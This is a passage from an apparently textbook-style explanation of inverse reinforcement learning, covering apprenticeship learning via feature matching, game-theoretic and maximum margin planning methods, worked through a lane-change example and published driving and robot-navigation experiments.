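The guarantee resolves much of the concern about non-uniqueness. If the aim is good driving and the features cover everything the driver cares about, the driver is also indifferent between left and right. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach as a common way around non-identifiability in general. The approach assumes that the expert's performance exceeds some acceptable threshold and looks for a policy that does at least as well. The learner's performance is then acceptable even if nobody knows the reward.

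However, the guarantee covers performance only in the environment where the features match, so it would not have prevented the loss of 0.542 on the two-lane road.

### How many rounds and how many recordings

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The proof tracks the distance from μE to the closest mixture so far. While that distance exceeds ε, the planner's next policy scores at least as well as the expert under the current weights, so mixing it in must bring the closest point nearer by at least a fixed factor. For the lane-change car, with k = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula in the proof allows about 198,000 rounds. The two-feature run needed one planning step.

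Their paper also gives a *projection method*, which avoids the quadratic program. It keeps a running point, moves it in a straight line towards the newest policy's μ, stopping where it is closest to μE, and uses the remaining gap as the next weights. On the lane-change car, it gives the same first direction, (1, −2.71), and the same final policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to minimise a convex function over a region with flat sides. The paper also adds steps that move away from poor corners of the region. With these steps, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

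*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) identifies the maximum margin version as a stronger form of Frank–Wolfe that re-optimises over all the policies found so far, and concludes that it has a better theoretical convergence rate than the projection version. It adds that the 2004 experiments had already shown this advantage, but Abbeel and Ng report that the two versions converged at similar speeds on a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, with the projection version slightly ahead.

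A second theorem concerns the number of recordings, m. For the learner to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Half of the permitted error is for estimating μE and half is for the algorithm. The estimate for each feature is an average of independent recordings, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays. With k = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 175,000 recordings. This number allows for an endless drive, where the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Using the three-step total of 2.71 instead lowers it to about 12,900. But one recording is enough here, because the left car drives the same route every time.

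The bound is loose in realistic problems too. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates that guaranteeing a policy loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence would require 1,624,056 demonstrations, and calls such bounds "highly impractical". In the grid experiment, Abbeel and Ng's learner approached the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. More recordings only make the estimate of μE more accurate, and the left car and the right car would still tie if μE were known exactly.

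### An exit on the left

A driver may also gain 0.5 for each step in the left lane because the exit is on that side. This reward lies outside the span of the two features, so the guarantee does not cover it. A learner that goes right matches both features exactly but loses 1.355 under this reward.

For such rewards, Abbeel and Ng bound the extra loss by a constant times the largest error. An error of at most e per step can change one policy's value by at most 2.71e over three steps, so it can change the difference between two policies' values by at most 5.42e. With e = 0.5, the loss could be as large as 2.71.

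Subtracting 0.25 from the reward at every step tightens the limit without changing any comparison between policies. The error is then +0.25 in the left lane and −0.25 elsewhere. With e = 0.25, the limit is 5.42 × 0.25 = 1.355, which is exactly what the right-going learner loses, so the left and right cars are the worst case the limit allows. On an endless drive, the discounted steps total 10 instead of 2.71, and the learner would lose 5 by taking the same exit.

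The bound is correct, but the observer cannot calculate it from the data, because a driver with an exit on the left and a driver without one can produce identical recordings. To calculate it, the observer would have to know in advance how much the features leave out.

Adding "in the left lane" as a third feature removes the loss. Starting from "stay" again, the first weights are (0.252, −0.684, 0.684), which make the left route the only optimal one, so the learner goes left. It would get the same weights from a driver who had no exit to reach and went left by chance. That driver loses nothing by going left, so the extra feature prevents a loss in both cases, even though the weight of 0.684 may describe a preference the driver does not have.

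### Apprenticeship as a game

A learner that matches the expert also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works in both directions, so the learner does almost as well as the expert and almost as badly. They replace matching with a game between two players. The apprentice chooses a mixed policy, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert:

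v* = max over mixed policies of min over w of [w·μ − w·μE].

The opponent's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so whoever defines the features must know the sign of every weight in advance and define each feature so that more of it is better. For the lane-change car, both features describe things the driver dislikes, so both need a minus sign.

The apprentice can always achieve v* ≥ 0, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is the left car, v* is zero. To do at least as well as the expert on the middle-lane feature, the apprentice has to leave the middle lane at once and stay out, but it can go left or right. Knowing that the driver dislikes lane changes rules out the wrong sign from the first run and reduces the wedge of feasible weights from about 27% of all directions to about 19%, but it does not break the tie between left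 and right.

The game gives a different answer for a poor driver. An expert who waits behind the lorry for one step, leaves, and then returns has μ = (1.71, 1.81) in the original features. Abbeel and Ng's learner would reproduce those totals. The game's best mixture stays behind the lorry with probability 0.30 and leaves for good with probability 0.70, which beats the expert by about 1.006 under every permitted choice of weights. The opponent's best weights penalise a lane change 2.71 times as heavily as a step in the middle lane. These weights are the least favourable for the apprentice and do not estimate what the driver wants.

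To solve the game, Syed and Schapire keep a weight for each of the k features and update the weights in each round. The planner finds an optimal policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The final policy is a mixture that picks each round's policy with equal probability. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method.

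They tested both methods on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, and another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, taught by the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
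| Game method, taught by the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, taught by the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, taught by the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The improvement comes from the signs of the features. With no expert, the game method produced a car that drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and had no collisions, just as it did after watching the bad expert. If that expert actually wanted to hit other cars, the projection method would have followed the driver's wishes and the game method would have gone against them.

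Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the feature's sign is unknown. When every feature is included with its negative, v* is zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

Their theorem also gives the loss for rewards outside the span as 2ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest error per step. With the exit's error of 0.25 and γ = 0.9, this is 5, which agrees with the loss on the endless drive. Their bound on the number of recordings is lower than Abbeel and Ng's only when there are more than nine features, because it drops the factor k but splits the permitted error three ways, which puts 18 in place of 2k. In the comparison in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it requires 3,654,126 demonstrations, more than twice Abbeel and Ng's figure. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds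 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to match a limit on the loss that the paper's own Bayesian method obtained from one.

### Non-negative weights in the textbook's code

*Imitation Learning* gives the quadratic program for step 2 with no restriction on the signs of the weights, but the code a few pages later requires every weight to be at least zero. This constraint is half of Syed and Schapire's assumption. The chapter omits the other half, which is that features are defined so that more of each is better.

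The difference matters for the lane-change car, whose driver wants to avoid the middle lane. The code starts from "stay" and cannot give the middle lane a negative weight, so the widest margin it can find is t = 1, with w = (1, 0). The planner then returns a policy that changes lane at every step, with μ = (2.71, 0.9). In the second round, no non-negative weights favour the expert, because the expert makes fewer lane changes than this policy and spends less time in the middle lane. The best margin is zero, so the code stops as if it had succeeded.

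The closest mixture of the two policies has probability 0.717 of following the one that changes lane at every step, and otherwise follows the one that stays behind the lorry. Its μ is (1.94, 1.41), at a distance of 1.70 from the expert's (1, 0). Under the true weights, it loses 1.60. The proof that a small margin implies a close match does not hold here, because the weights that would have revealed the mismatch have a negative entry.

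Deleting the restriction fixes the code. Redefining the second feature as "outside the middle lane" also works for this run. With the new feature, the expert has μ = (1, 2.71) and "stay" has (0, 0), so the first weights are (0.346, 0.938), which the code allows, and the planner leaves the middle lane at once. The run ends in a perfect match, and the left and right cars are still tied.

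## Simulated drivers with different styles

The lane-change car makes three decisions, and its true reward is known. The driving experiment in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper is closer to how the method would be used in practice. Abbeel or Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes, and the algorithm had to learn that driving style from the recording.

### The highway simulator

The car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 m/s (56 mph), faster than all the other cars. It has five actions: three steer it smoothly into the left, middle or right lane, and two take it off the road to the left or right, where it drives parallel to the highway. The car cannot brake, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

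Five of the 15 features give the car's position (off-road left, left lane, middle lane, right lane, off-road right). The other ten give the distance to the closest car in the current lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2. A distance of 0 means a collision.

The simulator runs at ten steps per second, so a two-minute demonstration contains 1,200 samples. Abbeel and Ng recorded one demonstration for each of five styles:

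- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, and prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off-road.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: keep to the right lane, and leave the road only when a car there is in the way.
- *Right lane nasty*: drive off-road on the right, but return to the road to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, which means crashing into those in the way.

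For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, using a planner that solved a simplified, discretised version of the driving problem. A person then looked at the resulting policies and picked one.

### How well the features match

Abbeel and Ng report six of the 15 features for the human driver and for the chosen policy.

| Style | Who drives | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
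|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Human | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learner | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Nasty | Human | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learner | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| Right lane nice | Human | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| | Learner | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
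| Right lane nasty | Human | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| | Learner | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
| Middle lane | Human | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learner | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The five position figures in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, and every figure for the human driver corresponds to a whole number of samples out of 1,200. The figures therefore appear to be undiscounted shares of driving time. For example, the nice driver's 0.5983 in the right lane is 718 samples, or 71.8 seconds.

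The learner closely matches four of the five driving styles. The exception is the nasty style, for which the human spends 0.4667 of the time in the middle lane (56 seconds) and the learner spends 0.3196 (about 38 seconds). Over the six features, the distance between the human and the learner is 0.187 for this style, more than three times the distance for any other.

Whether this mismatch matters depends on what the driver wanted. The nasty driver wanted collisions, and the learner has slightly more of them. The weights that produced the learner's policy are nearly equal for the middle lane (0.0487) and the right lane (0.0576), so driving in one instead of the other hardly changes the reward. Under those weights, these six features give the learner a reward of 0.081 per step and the human 0.078. But a driver who cared only about being in the middle lane, with a weight of 1, would get 0.147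 less reward per step by driving as the learner does.

The two right-lane styles have almost opposite positions. The nice version spends 0.7058 of the time in the right lane and 0.2908 off-road on the right, while the nasty version spends 0.2908 in the right lane and 0.7058 off-road. If both drivers met the same traffic, one would be on the road roughly when the other was off it. Even so, two demonstrations driven by hand agreeing to a tenth of a second is surprising, and the paper does not explain it.

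The position features are enough to tell these two policies apart, but not to show why the nasty driver keeps returning to the road. Judging from position alone, the driver could like being off-road and sometimes drift back. The collision feature makes the motive clearer, since the nasty driver spends 7.2 seconds in collisions and the nice driver spends none. The learned collision weight is 0.1079 for the nasty driver and −0.1056 for the nice one.

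### Left, right and the order of events

These features would separate the textbook's two cars, even though none of them counts lane changes. A car that starts in the middle lane and moves only left spends time in the left lane and none in the right lane, and a car that moves only right does the opposite.

However, the shares do not show the order in which a driver visits the lanes. Suppose two drivers each spend 40 seconds in the middle lane of an empty highway. One then spends 40 seconds in the left lane and 40 in the right, while the other does the reverse. Ignoring the time spent crossing between lanes, both drivers have a share of one third in every lane. But the first crosses one lane boundary to the left and two to the right, while the second crosses two to the left and one to the right. Discounting would distinguish them, because earlier time would count for more.

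None of Abbeel and Ng's 15 features measures how often a driver changes lanes, although their own description of good driving includes not changing lanes too often. A learner could therefore weave between lanes every few seconds and still have the same shares as an expert who changes lane twice. The distance features also cover only the current lane, so the reward cannot penalise cutting in close to a car in the next lane until the change has happened.

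*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses recordings of 47 people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. Moving left and moving right are separate actions, and the state includes the gaps ahead and behind in all three lanes. An observer can therefore count the lane changes in each direction and check whether drivers chose the side with more room.

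### Judging success by eye

Abbeel and Ng concluded that the algorithm was "qualitatively able to mimic the demonstrated driving style" in every case. Nobody had specified a true reward for any of the styles, so they could not calculate how much value the learner lost. They published videos of the demonstrations and the learned policies instead.

A person also chose the final policy from the algorithm's list. This is practical because, with 15 features, the theory requires the designer to examine at most 16 policies. But the person watching could use information that μ lacks, such as the order of lane changes or whether a swerve looked deliberate. The paper does not mention any judges who were unaware of the intended style. The experiment shows that the list contained a policy that looked right to someone, which is weaker evidence than if the algorithm had picked that policy itself.

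The weights are harder to assess than the driving.

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
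| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng say their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights" but that the values generally make intuitive sense. The nice driver's values make sense in that collisions have the most negative weight and the lanes are in the intended order, although the middle and left lanes are practically tied.

The middle-lane driver's weights are more doubtful. They penalize the right lane almost twice as much as the left, even though the driver never used either lane in the demonstration and nothing about the style favors one over the other. The difference probably reflects which rival policies the algorithm happened to find.

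This driver would stay in the middle lane with any collision weight from −0.8 to 1, because under the six reported weights every other position earns at least 0.82 less reward per step. The recording would therefore be the same whether the driver hated collisions or enjoyed them, even though the reported collision weight, 0.0094, seems to fit someone who ignores other cars.

The six reported weights do not explain the policy learned for the right-lane nasty driver. The right lane has a slightly higher weight than driving off-road on the right, and collisions add to the reward, so these weights favour staying in the right lane all the time, but the learner is off-road 73% of the time. This must be due to the nine distance weights that the paper does not report, or to the planner's simplifications.

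### Lawful and outlaw drivers

Six years later, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods using numerical measures. They also used a simulated highway, but their car can drive at different speeds, from 1 to 4. Their "lawful" driver goes fast but does not speed in the right lane, while their "outlaw" goes fast except near police cars.

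A weighted sum of separate speed and lane features cannot express either rule. Suppose the reward is a × (driving fast) + b × (in the right lane). Speeding up then changes the reward by a in every lane. The lawful driver needs a to be positive outside the right lane and negative inside it, which is impossible.

Feature expectations have the same limitation, since they do not record which properties occurred at the same time. A driver who is fast only outside the right lane can have the same feature expectations as one who is fast only inside it, although the first obeys the lawful rule and the second breaks it constantly. A combined feature, "fast and in the right lane", separates them, because it is always 0 for the first driver.

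Levine and colleagues developed FIRL, which builds such combinations automatically. It starts from a large collection of simple features and uses logical "and" to join those relevant to the expert's behaviour. They compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning (MMP), and MMPBoost, which extends MMP by training classifiers to construct new features. Since MMPBoost has no built-in way to discard irrelevant features, they also ran two versions of it that each started from a single feature, either driving at speed 1 or being in the middle lane.

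The table gives the percentage of actions each method predicted wrongly, the distance between its feature expectations and the expert's, and its average speed.

| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
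| MMPBoost, from speed | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, from lane | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than random driving on every measure. This does not contradict their guarantee, which applies to a mixed policy and requires an accurate estimate of μ. Either choosing a single policy or having too few demonstrations could produce a poor match.

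On the lawful task, MMPBoost with the speed feature matches the expert's average speed to three decimal places, and its misprediction rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than FIRL's. But Levine and colleagues found from the videos that its lawful driver sometimes speeds in the right lane and its outlaw often speeds near police cars. The method can therefore match average speed without learning the rule that defines the style. Its larger feature distance, 0.088 against FIRL's 0.025, indicates a problem but doesn't show which rule the car breaks.

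FIRL also illustrates policy ambiguity. Its features are close to the expert's, yet it gets almost a quarter of the actions wrong. Some of these may be choices between equally good actions, but the count of wrong actions includes them along with real mistakes.

In 2011, the same researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun, tested methods against a known true reward in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They found the best policy under each learned reward and measured how much value it lost under the true one, both on the highway where the method had learned the reward and on four new, randomly generated highways. One task was to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle.

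The new method from Levine and colleagues represents the reward as a flexible, nonlinear function of the features. With discrete features, it was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highways, but much better on new ones. The earlier methods' rewards worked reasonably well on the training highways but depended on the wrong features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect linear methods such as maximum entropy to do about as well when the right features are already known.

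### Feature matching in newer experiments

Researchers still use feature matching, now with features that the algorithm learns. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, estimate the learner's feature expectations and subtract them from the expert's. They use this difference as the reward weights, as in the projection method, and gradually adjust the learner's policy to reduce it. The method needs only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions.

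The method was tested on ten simulated movement tasks, including running with a two-legged walker and jumping with a four-legged robot. The learner received one expert demonstration per task, and the results are averages over ten runs. Unlike the 2004 experiment, each task has a true reward, which was used to score the learned behaviour. The method had the highest average return on six tasks. It scored 799 on the four-legged jumping task, where the next best method scored 506. On the cheetah running task it scored 649, and the best method scored 782.

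These scores measure imitation, not reward recovery, and the method does not learn an explicit reward. If the two feature vectors matched perfectly, their difference would be zero, and so would the weights. The approach also assumes that the learned features can express the expert's reward. Jain and colleagues consider this plausible because the features distinguish many kinds of behaviour, and they take their good results as support. But a high return does not show that the learner moves as the expert does, since the left and right cars would get identical scores under the weights (−0.2, −1).

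*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does interpret the weights in its experiment. It infers the preferences of payment fraudsters from their transactions at Ant International, a digital payment company. An action is the next payment, including its card, device, amount and timing. Some features combine an action with the response to the previous payment, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection. These combinations serve the same purpose as "fast and in the right lane".

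The method repeatedly compares the fraudsters' average features μE with the learner's μπ, and minimises

θ·(μπ − μE) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where θ holds the reward weights and λ sets a penalty on large ones. The first term raises the weight of any feature that the learner produces too rarely and lowers the weight of any that it produces too often. With the learner's behaviour held fixed and no other limits on the weights, the minimum is at θ = (μE − μπ)/λ. The final weights therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the fraudsters' behaviour.

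He and colleagues report that adding the generated payment sequences to the training data improved fraud detectors more than adding data from other generation methods, and that online tests confirmed the benefit. Analysts also used the weights to locate suspicious parts of real transaction histories. But better detection does not show that the weights are the fraudsters' own, because another reward that produced the same sequences would help the detectors equally.

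Testing the reward itself requires using it for something new. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that does not match features. The method first models how the expert chooses actions, then infers the values and rewards that would explain those choices. The paper tests whether the recovered reward can train a controller and whether it separates good trajectories from bad ones. Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so more than one reward can pass even these tests.

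## Route-planning robots and the demand for a clear winner

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm requires the same margin over every rival policy, whether the rival differs from the expert at one step or at all of them. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires a wider margin over rivals that behave less like the expert.

Maximum margin inverse reinforcement learning has been applied to mobile robots that cross open country. The robot's map gives every cell a cost, which is a negative reward, and a planner finds the path to the goal with the lowest total cost. Drawing a good path is much easier than setting the costs by hand, so the method learns the costs from paths that people draw.

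### A margin that grows with the difference

A *loss function* L measures how far a rival's behaviour is from the expert's. On a map, the simplest loss counts the cells that the rival visits and the expert does not. Ideally, the expert's value would exceed each rival's by at least the rival's loss, so a path that strays into one cell would have to be worse by 1, and a path that strays into fifty would have to be worse by 50. Often no weights achieve this. The method therefore adds a *slack variable* ζ, the amount by which the expert may fall short, and solves this problem:

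minimise ζ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to w·μE + ζ ≥ w·μ + L(μ) for every policy.

The second term keeps the weights small, as the limit on the length of w does in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The positive constant λ sets how much small weights matter compared with small slack. With several demonstrations, each has its own map and slack, and the program finds one w that minimises the average slack plus the same penalty on the weights.

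At the optimum, ζ equals the largest shortfall over all policies. There are far too many policies to check one by one, but a planner can find the worst case in a single run, because the loss adds up step by step just as the reward does. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Add each step's loss to its reward and plan for the total. This gives the rival μ* with the largest w·μ + L(μ).
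3. Replace w with w − α(μ* − μE + λw), where α is a small step size.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The third step is a *subgradient* step, which extends gradient descent to functions with sharp corners. It raises the weights of features the expert has more of than the rival, lowers the weights of those the expert has less of, and shrinks all the weights slightly. Adding the loss in step 2 makes bad routes look better during training than they will afterwards, so the expert's route has to outscore them by a margin.

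Ratliff and colleagues learn a reward in order to reproduce the expert's behaviour, including on new maps with different starts and goals. They do not assume that the expert is maximising any reward.

### Following roads and hiding in trees

In the first experiment, the robot's map was a colour satellite image. The features were five colour classes, plus smoothed versions that indicated what was nearby. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues trained the planner twice on the same region, each time with one example path. The first path followed a road. According to their project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, the second soon left the road and continued to the goal under cover of thick vegetation. On a region the planner had not seen, the costs learned from the first path produced routes along roads, and those learned from the second produced routes through trees.

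One example was enough in each case because the features distinguish roads from trees. The experiment does not show why anyone would choose the trees, since a driver looking for shade could draw the same path as one trying to hide. The results also consist of pictures of a few paths and do not include how often the planner succeeded.

The second experiment used laser scans from a helicopter. On new terrain, the learned paths often matched the expert's, and when they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the expert's next move from local features. It was right about 70–85% of the time, but its paths were poor because a few wrong moves can take a robot far off course. Costs learned from regions that a person had labelled as low-cost or high-cost also gave much worse paths, even though the labels contained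 more explicit information than the example paths.

A later version of the method, LEARCH, can learn nonlinear costs. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell) reports that LEARCH's maps guided Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, over more than 600 km of monitored driving. In two comparisons on the same courses, Crusher drove 2–3% farther with the learned maps than with hand-engineered ones, but the total cost of the terrain it crossed was 23% lower in one comparison and 15% lower in the other. The cost figures came from Crusher's onboard perception system, which engineers had tuned over several years. They are good evidence that the routes were safer, but they do not show whether the learned costs match those of the people who drew the examples.

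### The left car against the right car

The lane-change car is not among the examples that Ratliff and colleagues tested, but their program is easy to apply to it. Let the left car be the expert, and let the loss be the number of steps a rival spends in a lane that the left car was not in at that time. A car that moves left, stays there and then returns to the middle has a loss of 1. The right car has a loss of 3, the largest possible. With the original two features, the solution follows in three steps:

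1. Both cars have μ = (1, 0), so the right car's constraint is w₁ + ζ ≥ w₁ + 3. The slack is therefore at least 3 for all weights.
2. At w = 0, every policy has value zero, so the slack equals the largest loss, which is 3.
3. Any other w has a slack of at least 3 and also adds the positive amount (λ/2)‖w‖². The only optimum is therefore w = 0, however small λ is.

Ratliff and colleagues penalised the squared slack in their experiments, which gives the same answer. They also build the discount into the frequencies. If the loss is discounted in the same way, the right car's loss is 2.71 instead of 3, but the optimum is still zero.

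The zero reward makes all 17 routes equally good, so the planner may stay behind the lorry, a loss of 2.51 for the driver under the true weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did better, as it at least left the middle lane.

The algorithm may find a useful reward before its weights shrink to zero. In the first round, eight routes tie for the largest loss because they never enter the left lane. If the planner returns the right car, the features cancel and the weights stay at zero. If it returns the car that never leaves the lorry, the new weights are α(1, −2.71), which favour leaving the middle lane at once. From then on, the planner always returns the right car, whose features cancel the expert's, so each round just multiplies the weights by 1 − αλ. Stopping early would leave small weights that still favour getting away from the lorry.

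### Slack as a warning sign

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ended with a perfect match on this road and no sign of a problem. Maximum margin planning ends with a slack of 3 out of a possible 3, from which an engineer can tell that the expert's route does not stand out from its rivals. The planner can also show which rival is responsible, and for any weights strictly inside the wedge of feasible rewards, it is the right car.

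But the left and right cars differ in more than one way. The driver may have an exit on the left, prefer the view from that side, or have picked a side at random. The slack is 3 in each case, so it does not show which feature to add, or whether to add one.

The features may also fail to distinguish timing rather than direction. Suppose they count left and right lane changes separately, and the expert waits one step, moves left and then returns. A driver who makes the same moves immediately with probability 0.9, and otherwise never leaves the middle lane, has the same μ. This driver's average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so the slack is at least 1.9 for all weights.

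Slack can also come from careless demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues describe a person who draws a path far around an obstacle, across ground that looks the same everywhere. A more direct path has a lower total cost whenever costs are positive, so no positive cost function makes the drawn path optimal. The slack could be the same whether the person drew carelessly or wanted to keep a distance that the features do not measure.

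### Changing the loss, the features or the demonstrations

The result for the lane-change car depends on using a loss that distinguishes left from right and features that do not. An engineer can remove this conflict by changing either the loss or the features. The table gives the solutions when λ is small.

| Loss counts steps | Features | Demonstrations | Average slack | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
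| In a different lane from the expert | Changes lane, in the middle | Left car | 3 | (0, 0) |
| In the middle lane | Changes lane, in the middle | Left car | 0 | (−0.093, −1.141) |
| In a different lane from the expert | Changes lane, in the middle, in the left lane | Left car | 0 | (−0.064, −0.064, 1.107) |
| In a different lane from the expert | Changes lane, in the middle, in the left lane | Left car and right car | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

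If the loss counts only steps in the middle lane, the right car's loss is zero and it no longer has to be worse than the left car. The weights then penalise lane changes and the middle lane, as the driver's true weights do. The slack is zero even though left and right are still tied, so zero slack shows only that the features capture the differences the loss counts, not that the features are complete.

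Adding a left-lane feature also removes the slack, but only if the reward for being in the left lane is at least 3/2.71 = 1.107 per step. Because the demand for a clear winner rules out indifference, a driver with no preference who happened to go left would appear to like the left lane very much. Under Abbeel and Ng's definition of an optimal policy, a left-lane weight of zero would explain the same drive.

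More recordings of the left car on the same road repeat the same constraint, so the result doesn't change. If the driver goes left on one drive and right on another, a positive weight on the left-lane feature reduces the slack for the first drive and increases it for the second by the same amount, so the average cannot fall below 3. The program again returns a reward of zero, although the driver avoided the lorry both times. Demonstrations on a different road could move the weights away from zero, but with the original two features, the slack on this road would still be at least 3.

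Giving each comparison between actions its own slack variable also helps. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) does this in a version that requires the expert's action to beat each alternative in each state by 1. Suppose the driver would move left whenever the car is in the middle lane and would stay in either outer lane. With a small penalty on slack, the solution for the lane-change car is proportional to (−4.6, −7). Moving right still ties with moving left, but each tie affects only its own slack variable, and the other comparisons still shape the reward. However, like Ng and Russell's margin between actions, this version requires the observer to know the driver's whole policy.

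### When no reward makes the behaviour clearly best

Ziebart and colleagues object that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. They say this happens often, because people behave imperfectly or because the planner's model leaves out part of the situation. It can also happen with a perfect driver and a perfect model of the road if two routes are equally good, as in the case of the left car.

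The slack variable partly solves this problem by guaranteeing that the program has a solution. When the demonstrations are only slightly imperfect, that solution can still be useful, as it was for Crusher. But even with slack, a bad example can spoil what the planner learns from good ones. In *Learning to Search*, the path drawn far around an obstacle keeps lowering the cost of grass. Ratliff and colleagues reduce this effect by scaling the expert's and the planner's visit counts to the same length before comparing them. They also let the planner treat any path in a narrow corridor around the example as correct. Both changes improved predictions on new paths.

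They suggest using several separate corridors when an expert considers two different routes equally good. This would work for the lane-change car if the loss were also zero in both corridors. But someone would first have to tell the program that left and right are equally good, which is part of what an observer wants to learn from the driver.

The other reply is to add features automatically. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, introduced MMPBoost, which repeats these steps:

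1. Fit the weights with the current features.
2. Run the planner with the loss added, to find the strongest rival path.
3. Label the feature values along the rival path +1 and those along the expert's path −1.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

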